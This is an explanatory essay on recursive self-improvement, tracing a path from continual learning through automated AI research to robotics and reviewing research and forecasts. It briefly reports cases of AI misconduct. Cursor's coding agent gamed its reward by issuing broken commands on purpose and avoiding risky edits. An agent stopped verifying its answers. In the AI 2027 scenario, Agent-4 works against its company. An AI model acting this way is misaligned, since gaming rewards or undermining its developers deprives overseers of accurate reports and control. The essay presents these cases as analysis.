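# Recursive self-improvement as a development sequence: from continual learning to automated AI research to robotics

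## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems contribute to the development of better AI systems, which then contribute more. The term covers partial contributions, such as writing code for human researchers, as well as research that AI systems carry out from start to finish. Some forecasters expect the process to run as a development sequence, from AI systems that keep learning, through automated AI research, to robots and factories that owe little or nothing to human engineers. Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

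1. AI systems come to learn continually. A system already in use gets lastingly better from its own experience, without a separate training run that people plan.
2. Continual learning makes these systems able to do AI research.
3. Automated research improves AI fast enough to sustain itself.
4. The improved systems acquire embodied capability, which is skill at perceiving and acting in the physical world through a robot or other machine.
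5. They acquire that skill, and then build the machines, without human engineering.

Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it would be false if AI systems came to automate research without ever learning continually. Premise 3 requires more than a one-time boost, because the improvements have to continue even as new discoveries get harder to make.

### Weights, training, inference, compute and agents

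Today's leading AI models are artificial neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through an enormous number of additions and multiplications. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. They store what the model has learned, and a company can copy the file containing them as often as it likes.

Training is the process that sets the weights. The network first predicts the next fragment of text across something like the whole internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as coding problems and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely.

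Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer from input text, normally without changing the model's weights. The model can still adapt to the text in its input, which researchers call in-context learning, but that adaptation is lost once the text is gone. Continual learning means improvement that persists after the task ends.

Compute is the processing power used in developing and running AI, commonly measured by the number of arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of AI development written as a story. AI companies also need compute to run experiments and AI workers, and chips used for one purpose are unavailable for the others. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, doubling the compute for inference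 (running a trained model) lets a company run twice as many copies of the model, while doubling the compute for training makes the model better.

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor and choosing each step based on the last result. For example, a chatbot might suggest a correction to a program, while a coding agent can take the request from a workplace chat, find the fault, change the code and test it. People use the term "AI workforce" to mean many copies of such agents running at once.

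### From Good's machine to automated AI research

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then follow, after which people would no longer need to work.

Good's better-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, dates its writing to 1964. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.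 The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good's conclusion held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". When the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*, he included both this condition and Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century.

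Good's reasoning starts from a machine that outperforms people at every intellectual task. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that less is needed in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a June 2024 chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research," he wrote. An AI researcher reads the literature, thinks of questions, codes experiments, interprets the results and starts again. A system could do all of this on a computer, without being able to do physical work.

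Aschenbrenner then estimated that AI companies could run an automated workforce equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed that the companies would have tens of millions of chips by 2027 and that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens, or word fragments, a minute. He argued that progress would speed up only tenfold, because compute for experiments would still be limited. That would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. He put the trend at half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade's progress would make algorithms about 100,000 times as efficient.

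Robots come later in this account. Aschenbrenner regards robotics as mainly a problem of machine-learning algorithms, with the hardware well on its way to being solved. Language model developers could train on data from the internet, but no comparable store of robot actions exists, so robot developers have to rely on simulation and other methods. He expects automated researchers to work those methods out. He thinks physical testing and the slow start of robot production might add a few years, but no more.

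Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most such narratives never specify exactly what has to be solved in robotics. The list above therefore includes a separate premise for the step from better AI to capable robots. In his chapter, Aschenbrenner counts learning from the experience of many copies among the advantages that automated researchers would have once they exist, and he does not treat continual learning as a precondition.

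### The sequence as a story: *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards. The year in the title was the single most likely one in their forecasts, but their median dates were somewhat later, as they added in a November 2025 note.

In the story, AI speeds up research before continual learning begins. By early 2026, a model named Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI. A year later, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 almost continuously on video games, coding challenges and research tasks, updating its weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. It almost fits premise 1, but it is not a deployed system that improves from its own work, because OpenBrain plans and runs the training.

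Automated research takes up most of 2027. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 help find the advances behind Agent-3, including a form of memory and reasoning that does not use written text. In March OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Algorithmic progress speeds up only fourfold, because more coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work limit the pace. OpenBrain still relies on people for research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. By June most of its human staff can no longer contribute usefully. In September a single copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person. About 300,000 copies, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human, speed up algorithmic progress about fiftyfold, limited mainly by compute for experiments.

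The plot divides after researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5. During 2028, Agent-5 plans new factories in special economic zones, and human workers build them by following its detailed instructions on smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

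In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with models that people can oversee more easily. One of them designs robots at superhuman speed by February 2028, but "the bottleneck is physical" because OpenBrain has to buy and convert car factories, and assembling and transporting the machines takes time. The design work also draws on existing robots. By 2027 in the story, companies such as Tesla have large fleets of them, which supply far more training data than earlier robotics had.

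### Assistance, compounding and autonomy

People who talk about AI "improving itself" often conflate three things: AI helping with research, the resulting gains making AI more helpful, and this loop continuing without people.

The claim that AI assists AI research is the weakest of these. Toner and colleagues apply the term "AI R&D automation" to any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development, even slightly. They report that some observers see present uses as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see them as ordinary tools, like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

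For AI progress to compound, AI systems must help build systems that are better at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces still better systems, which enlarge it again. Chip design has long had similar feedback, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over, because each advance would then speed up a larger share of the work.

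In this argument, an "intelligence explosion" is an acceleration that fits years of AI advances into months or less. A software intelligence explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code alone, on roughly the same hardware. Software matters because a company can start using an improved model almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

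Autonomy means that AI systems run the entire research process. Autonomous research could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the AI systems improved. Research can also accelerate before it is fully autonomous. In Aschenbrenner's more gradual timeline, AI systems more than triple the pace of progress by automating over 90% of the work, while people do the rest. OpenBrain's research also accelerates before it becomes nearly autonomous. Agent-1 assists, Agent-2's work on Agent-3 compounds while people manage it, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with hardly any human contribution.

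### Without human design, labour or approval

In premise 5, "without human engineering" means that AI designs the robot's body, its control software and the factory that makes it, with no people involved in the design. People might still do the building and might still have to give permission.

In ordinary industry, engineers design production lines that run with few workers, so physical labour is automated while humans still do the design. In the sequence described here, design is automated before physical labour. Aschenbrenner expects factories to go from human management to AI direction of human workers, and only then to operation by robots. In the middle stage, humans do little of the design but a great deal of the physical labour, much like in the special economic zones that *AI 2027* describes in 2028.

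Human labour may be the harder part to remove. A participant in Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* points out that robots can walk and pick things up but are far less dexterous than human hands. AI systems could therefore be able to design every machine they need and still depend on people to assemble those machines.

Approval concerns who holds authority. Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions in 2028, although officials almost always accept its recommendations. Even if AI did all the design and robots did all the work, a government could require a human signature for every new factory. This requirement would slow construction, but humans would not be doing any of the engineering.

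### How the links can fail separately

The argument depends on all five premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33%. The 80% figure is only illustrative, and the result would not be the probability of capable robots or of automated research, because either could be developed in another way.

The early stages of *AI 2027* show one such route, in which AI speeds up research before continuous training begins. An 80,000 Hours article describes another. It separates the intelligence explosion from an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates once robots and automated factories can make more of themselves. Many economists who take these feedback loops seriously expect little from better algorithms, but think growing chip production and robot workers would transform the economy gradually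 over five to twenty years. On that view, capable robots could still arrive and multiply even if premise 3 failed.

The sequence could also break later, if AI research accelerated sharply but robotics did not follow. 80,000 Hours argues that the intelligence explosion would then fizzle out once extra disembodied intelligence stopped being useful. At that point, everyone might have the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision, and another AI chip would no longer earn back its manufacturing cost.

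## Continual learning: what it is and how far it has come

Under Premise 1, a system learns continually if its improvement lasts, comes from its own experience, and doesn't require anyone to plan a separate training run. Researchers used to mean something narrower. According to the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), classical work assumed that a model learns in a dedicated training stage, that its abilities are stored in its weights, and that people supply the data. Work on language-model agents has loosened all three assumptions. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an agent learns continually if it uses its past work and the feedback on that work to update its weights, the information stored outside them, or both.

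### One assistant in its sixth month

Suppose a building firm starts using an AI assistant in January to check suppliers' invoices. In February an accountant corrects it for wrongly assuming that one supplier's prices include tax. When the same supplier sends another invoice in June, how the assistant handles it depends on its design.

If the assistant has only in-context learning, it can use the correction only while the conversation stays in its input. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that models with room for a million tokens are very good at learning within that space. But if the job produced 20,000 tokens each workday, that space would fill up in ten weeks, and the February correction would be gone by June.

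An assistant that keeps written notes could record "this supplier quotes before tax" in a file and read the file before each job. With retrieved memory, it would instead search a large store of past cases and load the few that look relevant. Both meet the three conditions if the assistant writes the entries itself. Looking things up in a manual written by someone else isn't learning. Notes are less suited to knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an experienced accountant's sense that an invoice looks wrong.

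Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. If the firm's engineers collected six months of corrections and fine-tuned the model on them, the lesson would last, but people would have planned the training run. The developer's regular releases are even further from continual learning. A new model released in May could be far better at reading invoices and still have no information about this supplier. An assistant that updated its own weights every night from the day's corrections would meet all three conditions.

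*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) proposes stricter criteria. The system must learn throughout, without being told which task it is doing or when the task changes, and without having its surroundings reset. Under these criteria, the assistant would have to notice for itself that the supplier had changed its billing.

### Why new training damages old skills

The main technical obstacle to nightly weight updates is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. This happens because the training algorithm adjusts the weights using only the current batch of examples. For each weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error on that batch, then nudges the weight in the direction that lowers the error. The same weights also contribute to older skills, so the nudges change those too.

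For a small step, the effect on an old skill is approximately:

change in old error ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

Here η is the size of the step, and g_old and g_new list how steeply the error on the old and new material rises with each weight. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Learning the new material also helps the old skill if the dot product is positive, but raises the old error if it is negative, and after thousands of such harmful steps the skill may be gone. Ordinary training largely avoids this by shuffling all the material together, so later batches keep correcting the damage.

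Replay restores some of that shuffling by mixing saved old examples into the new batches, but keeping old data isn't always practical. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict machine maintenance at Bosch, where 25 product configurations entered production over five years and the machines generated too much sensor data to keep. Continual learning methods lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. These are narrow prediction models, though, and a general assistant has far more skills that it could lose.

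Another approach is to penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old skills. The algorithm then minimises:

error on new material + λ × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was, and λ sets how strongly to protect the past. If λ is too high, the model can hardly learn anything new. A related method, self-distillation, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead. Harrington and colleagues tested it in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) by training an 8-billion-parameter model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. Of the eight methods they tried, only this one finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. They also found severe forgetting without any change to the weights. A method that rewrites the model's instructions gained almost 40% on the financial questions and lost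 nearly all of it after the biology stage.

Separate modules confine new learning to a small part of the network. Sparse memory finetuning adds a large table of memory entries to the model, and each update changes only the entries that the current material uses most. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The sparse method learned more of the new facts and forgot much less general knowledge and mathematics. Its advantage was less clear in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt the method on a very small model. The model's score on a medical exam rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while its scores on two tests of forgetting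 stayed within about a point of the original. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

### SEAL, Nested Learning and test-time training

In most of these methods, people decide what the model trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which the model writes its own training data. SEAL has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", typically a list of statements that follow from the passage, and a program fine-tunes the model on it. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of the kinds of self-edit that led to better answers.

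The 7-billion-parameter model started at 32.7% on these questions. Training on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5%. Training on implications the model wrote itself raised it to 39.7% before any reinforcement learning and to 47.0% after two rounds. Training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, a smaller model chose its own training settings. After reinforcement learning, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. That test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model of this size could solve them with the right settings.

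SEAL makes lasting changes, but Zweiger and colleagues found that accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as the model made further edits. Each passage also came with ready-made questions to score the edit, and nobody writes such questions when the accountant in the example corrects an invoice.

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) tried to reduce forgetting by changing the network's design. The paper compares today's language models to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and the present moment but forms no new long-term memories. In its account, the parts of a standard model change at two extreme speeds. The attention layers adapt to every new token, while the layers that store long-term knowledge stop changing when training ends.

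They propose filling the gap with a chain of memory blocks, each updated after a different number of steps. In the invoice assistant, one block might change every few documents and another every few thousand. The fast blocks pick up new information quickly, and if one of them overwrites something useful, a slower block may still hold it and can pass it back. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) wrote in *Introducing Nested Learning* that the goal is to "mitigate or even completely avoid" forgetting. The argument for mitigating it is stronger than the argument for avoiding it completely, since the slow blocks eventually change too. Behrouz and colleagues tested a model built this way, Hope, on tasks that included learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and they describe the results as promising.

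Test-time training updates a model's weights while the model is in use. The model trains briefly on each input, answers, and usually discards the update, so the original method is not continual learning. When Harrington and colleagues tested a version that resets after every input, it did not improve steadily across their three subjects. More recent systems keep the updates, so they can be compared directly with notes and context.

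### Context against weights in 2026

In November, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks in four settings, including repairing one code library and correcting queries on one financial database. The tasks within each setting had a lot in common, so experience with one could help with the next. The model attempted each task sixteen times, and the researchers scored those attempts before letting the model learn from them.

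| What the system carried forward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Past attempts, kept in the context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

With past attempts in its context, the agent didn't have to rediscover how its environment worked. On the database tasks, however, they also made it increasingly submit answers without first running a query to check them. Adding weight updates largely restored the checking. Self-distillation, another weight-update method, did slightly worse on its own than no learning.

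Whether weight updates or in-context learning works better may depend on the task. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that updates an agent's weights during deployment and reuses stored experience to learn more from each case. On one adversarial task, weight updates carried over better to later cases than in-context learning did, and caused less forgetting.

Larger models have been through a harder test, though without weight updates. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran leading models from the spring of 2026 through sequences of related problems in six fields. They scored each system twice, with and without its accumulated experience, and calculated:

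gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

This separates learning from ability the model already had. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, achieved 25.4% of the possible gain. Purpose-built memory systems mostly did worse. One that maintained a playbook of lessons achieved 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, about twice as much as the best system. Outdated beliefs were part of the problem. Halfway through one sequence, the researchers renamed and reformatted parts of a database, and systems often stuck to early, wrong assumptions even when feedback contradicted them.

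Memory systems look better when compared with a weaker baseline. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts and corrections from its work. Its success rate was 2.6 times that of the same model with a fixed reference library, and it solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from ordinary feedback, but it doesn't show that a memory system works better than keeping the whole history.

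The sequences in these experiments are short. Mirtaheri and colleagues used between 21 and 44 tasks per setting, and the longest sequence that Asawa and colleagues describe has 90 steps. An invoice assistant might get through that many in a morning, so neither result is much evidence of how it would perform in its sixth month of use.

### A system in commercial use

The coding company Cursor already updates a model's weights from its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process for Composer, the company's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version and converts them into rewards, based on signs such as whether a user kept an edit or sent an annoyed reply. It then adjusts all the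 weights, tests the result and releases it if nothing important has got worse.

The gains were modest. In a controlled comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor had earlier used the method on Tab, its code-completion model. The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

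Composer nearly meets all three conditions. Its improvements last and come from its own use. People built the pipeline but don't have to design each cycle. However, it learns what users want on average. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress, so a single accountant's correction would have almost no effect among millions of other reactions. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations.

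As of late 2026, an assistant that remembers its sixth month of work most likely relies on notes, retrieved memory or a long context, while its weights stay fixed between releases. Updating weights from live use works in at least one commercial product, in a field where feedback is plentiful and arrives within an hour. Nobody in this research has followed a general assistant through months of a job while it updated its own weights and kept its old skills.

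### What would make learning compound

Forecasters who expect AI systems to learn faster and faster, rather than at a steady rate, usually point to pooled experience or to systems that get better at learning.

In the interview with Amodei, Patel noted that copies of an AI system can share everything they know. Ten thousand copies of the invoice assistant, each working eight hours, would accumulate 80,000 hours of experience in a day, or about forty working years. Much of that experience would be repetitive, so the number of useful lessons would grow more slowly than the number of hours.

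Both ways of pooling exist. Cursor merges the reactions of many users into one set of weights that they all then use. In *Learning on the Job*, memories that one model had built up also helped a different model, and the transfer worked in both directions. However, a pooled lesson can be right in one place and wrong in another. If the "before tax" rule spread to every supplier, the assistant would make new mistakes. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), whose agent revises written skills after feedback, therefore measured how each revision affected other kinds of task as well as the one it came from.

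Pooling raises the rate of learning once. For the rate to keep rising, each lesson has to make later lessons easier, or the system has to improve how it learns. In SEAL, a small demonstration of the second, reinforcement learning made the model better at writing its own training material. The skill carried over when the researchers went from single passages to 200 at once, but after two rounds, further training brought diminishing returns. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit as any procedure a system uses to change itself so that it does better in future, including rewriting the software around the model, but the experiments restrict self-edits to training data and settings.

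Harrington and colleagues offer some evidence that lessons build on each other. They tested agents on chains of tasks in which earlier actions shaped later tasks. Both a playbook and fine-tuning beat the untrained model at every chain length, though success still fell as the chains got longer. Researchers have demonstrated pooling across copies and a single round of learning to learn, but they have not shown that either leads to acceleration.

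### Obstacles in a working system

Feedback from real work is sparse and easy to misread. The accountant may accept a wrong invoice because she is busy, or reject a correct one because the client changed his mind. A system that learns from such signals can also learn to game them, which is known as reward hacking. Cursor at first threw out examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue broken commands on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

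Every update also needs testing, and the number of tests grows as the system learns more. If each update adds one skill and developers test every skill after each update, n updates require n(n + 1)/2 tests, or 5,050 for 100 updates. Developers can test only a sample of skills instead, but they may miss one that broke. In SEAL, scoring one candidate edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required fine-tuning and evaluating a model.

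Serving a separate set of weights to each customer is expensive. A company normally handles many customers' requests together on chips that hold one shared set of weights. A private copy of a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 100 gigabytes per customer, at one byte per weight. Small add-ons such as LoRA take up far less space, although they can still cause forgetting. Keeping experience in the context avoids separate weights, but the model must process more text for every request.

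Safety testing also becomes harder. Developers usually test a model before release and assume that customers will use the same model. At one release every five hours, Composer could go through more than 800 versions in six months. Its automatic tests check for drops in performance and might not reveal that a model had become more willing to deceive users or help with a cyberattack. Freezing the weights doesn't remove the problem. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment, the agent stopped checking its database answers when only the record of its past work had changed.

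## Whether AI research can be automated without continual learning

Premise 2 holds that continual learning makes AI systems able to do AI research. This could mean that continual learning is necessary for automating AI research, that it is sufficient, or that it only speeds up automation that would happen anyway.

The answer also depends largely on how good the learning has to be. An assistant that writes and rereads its own notes already learns continually under premise 1, but people who call continual learning the missing ingredient usually mean learning on the job as quickly and flexibly as a person does.

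### The video editor

Dwarkesh Patel argued that continual learning is important in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. He rated the results five out of ten and still hired people, because the models didn't improve with practice. His human editors had improved over months by noticing small things about his taste and his audience. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human would.

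Patel thought written instructions were a poor substitute for this kind of learning. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and hands the next student notes on what went wrong, and he thought no one would learn to play that way. He had a similar problem with Claude Code, a coding agent that compresses long sessions into summaries. It would sometimes undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it.

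In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used this argument against people who expected rapid progress from more reinforcement learning. AI companies were buying practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach was "doomed" if a human-like learner was close, because such a learner could pick up Excel at work.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already questioned how often learning on the job was the obstacle. In a reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he pointed out that AI systems at the time couldn't match human software engineers who had just three hours for a task, which is too little time to build up much experience. He argued that the systems failed because they were bad agents or got confused, so he expected other improvements to matter more for most useful work.

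### A codebase as a substitute for experience

By February 2026, when Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, Patel had raised his rating of AI's clip selection to seven out of ten, but his complaint was the same. Amodei replied that an AI could learn the editor's job by using a computer to study previous interviews, read viewers' reactions, go through the edit history and question the staff. He guessed there was a 50% chance that, within one to three years, AI would match an editor with six months on the job.

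Amodei argued more broadly that two kinds of learning that models already have "may just be enough". Training gives a model much wider knowledge than any person has. In-context learning is like human learning on the job, though somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A model can take in a million words this way, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He was not sure that these two kinds of learning would be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he expected them to provide most of what it requires. He also thought researchers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

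Amodei's main evidence came from programming. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company was not among the main complaints about it. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an "external scaffold of memory", and he didn't know how many other jobs had one. Amodei thought this supported his case, because a model that can read a codebase into its context has learned what a new employee might need six months to learn.

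Patel's objection limits how far the success of coding agents carries over to other jobs. But it applies less to AI research than to video editing, because AI researchers mostly produce code, training settings, measurements and written discussion. This record has gaps, since a codebase often leaves out the versions that failed. A company trying to automate its research could, however, have its agents log every failed experiment, which is much easier than recording why a video editor thinks a joke has gone on too long.

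### Why Patel changed his mind

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away.

He had changed his mind about whether AI research requires learning on the job, but he had not concluded that models could now do it. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still described models as worse than humans at almost everything and said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor".

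Progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. He recalls that in 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. These systems succeeded without being able to learn an editor's job, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

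AI research has measurable targets too. The standard one in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the loss on text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of 3, and raising that to one in four would lower the loss to 2. An agent can change the training method, train a small model, check whether the loss fell and try again, without a person judging the result.

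Patel thinks this kind of search is worth even more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians care about many conjectures mainly for the theories that grow out of them. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI systems show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI systems had solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either, and that AI companies need theory less because they want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain them.

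Patel used the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes it could have been invented two years earlier, since many researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful. Patel infers that a system with enormous patience and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields could find many such combinations of existing ideas. But the invention looks easier in hindsight than it was, because in 2015 nobody knew which of the many available ideas belonged together.

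Models did worse on a more direct test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), David Owen of the research group Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Having a measurable target was not enough for either model to match the human method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

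### Choosing a metric that resists gaming

Cindy Wu, replying to Patel on X, objected that by assuming AI would automate the production of training data, he had skipped the work of turning fuzzy goals into measurable ones, which she called "most of the game of making AGI". Someone has to define a metric before an AI can improve on it, and a badly chosen one encourages reward hacking, as when Cursor's coding agent issued broken commands.

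Patel answered that loss on unseen text is what pretraining directly improves, not just a stand-in for progress. He suggested other measures that don't depend on any particular training method, such as how quickly a system masters a new video game, or whether one that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He also argued that good methods are useful beyond the metric on which they first showed gains. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images.

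On data, Patel cited a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The datasets improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field, so Patel expects AI systems to be able to do it too.

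His answer works best for pretraining. Loss on unseen text is hard to game as long as the text is new to the model and different enough from its training data. Later training, which shapes how a model behaves, has no comparable measure. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, raised this problem in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a debate Patel hosted that September. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a report on the debate by 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Schulman said that teams working on this stage need many people because people have to judge how a model should behave in countless situations. He expects that deciding what we want will be the last part of the work humans keep.

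In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Reed warns of a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. He argues that an AI improving itself against benchmarks in an isolated data centre would appear to approach superintelligence, but its gains would not carry over to the outside world. This is a serious problem for the claim that automated research leads quickly to general ability, but less of one for the narrower claim that AI can automate much of the research, since human researchers use the same benchmarks and also fool themselves with them.

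### Automated research as the source of continual learning

If Patel's newer view is right, the first two steps of the sequence could happen in the opposite order. AI systems that can't learn as people do would automate AI research, then discover how to build systems that can. Patel expects good automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects this to produce AI with the general abilities that current models lack.

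Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made the same argument in reply to the June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. Kokotajlo expected AI to become superhuman at coding first and to speed up research on algorithms. An advance expected in 2032 at the normal pace might then come within the year. Greenblatt also expected full automation of AI research before AI could match the best humans at learning from few examples. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), describes a similar route from a system that can take over only AI research to one that can automate all white-collar work.

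Continual learning could also be achieved without any single discovery. 张 reports that the researchers in the September debate expected the time between new models to shrink from three months to a week, then a day, then an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved. Each new model could train on a record of what the previous one had done. Once AI systems planned those training runs themselves, the result would satisfy premise 1.

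But automated researchers might not be able to discover human-like learning. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguished research with a clear target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to predict the next token across huge amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to human intuition, since no existing metric favored it. If human-like learning requires a similar intuition, AI systems could keep refining today's methods indefinitely without finding it.

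Nathan Lambert, who writes about language-model research, expects something close to this. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks experiments will become much easier, but the models will not become "dramatically different in nature".

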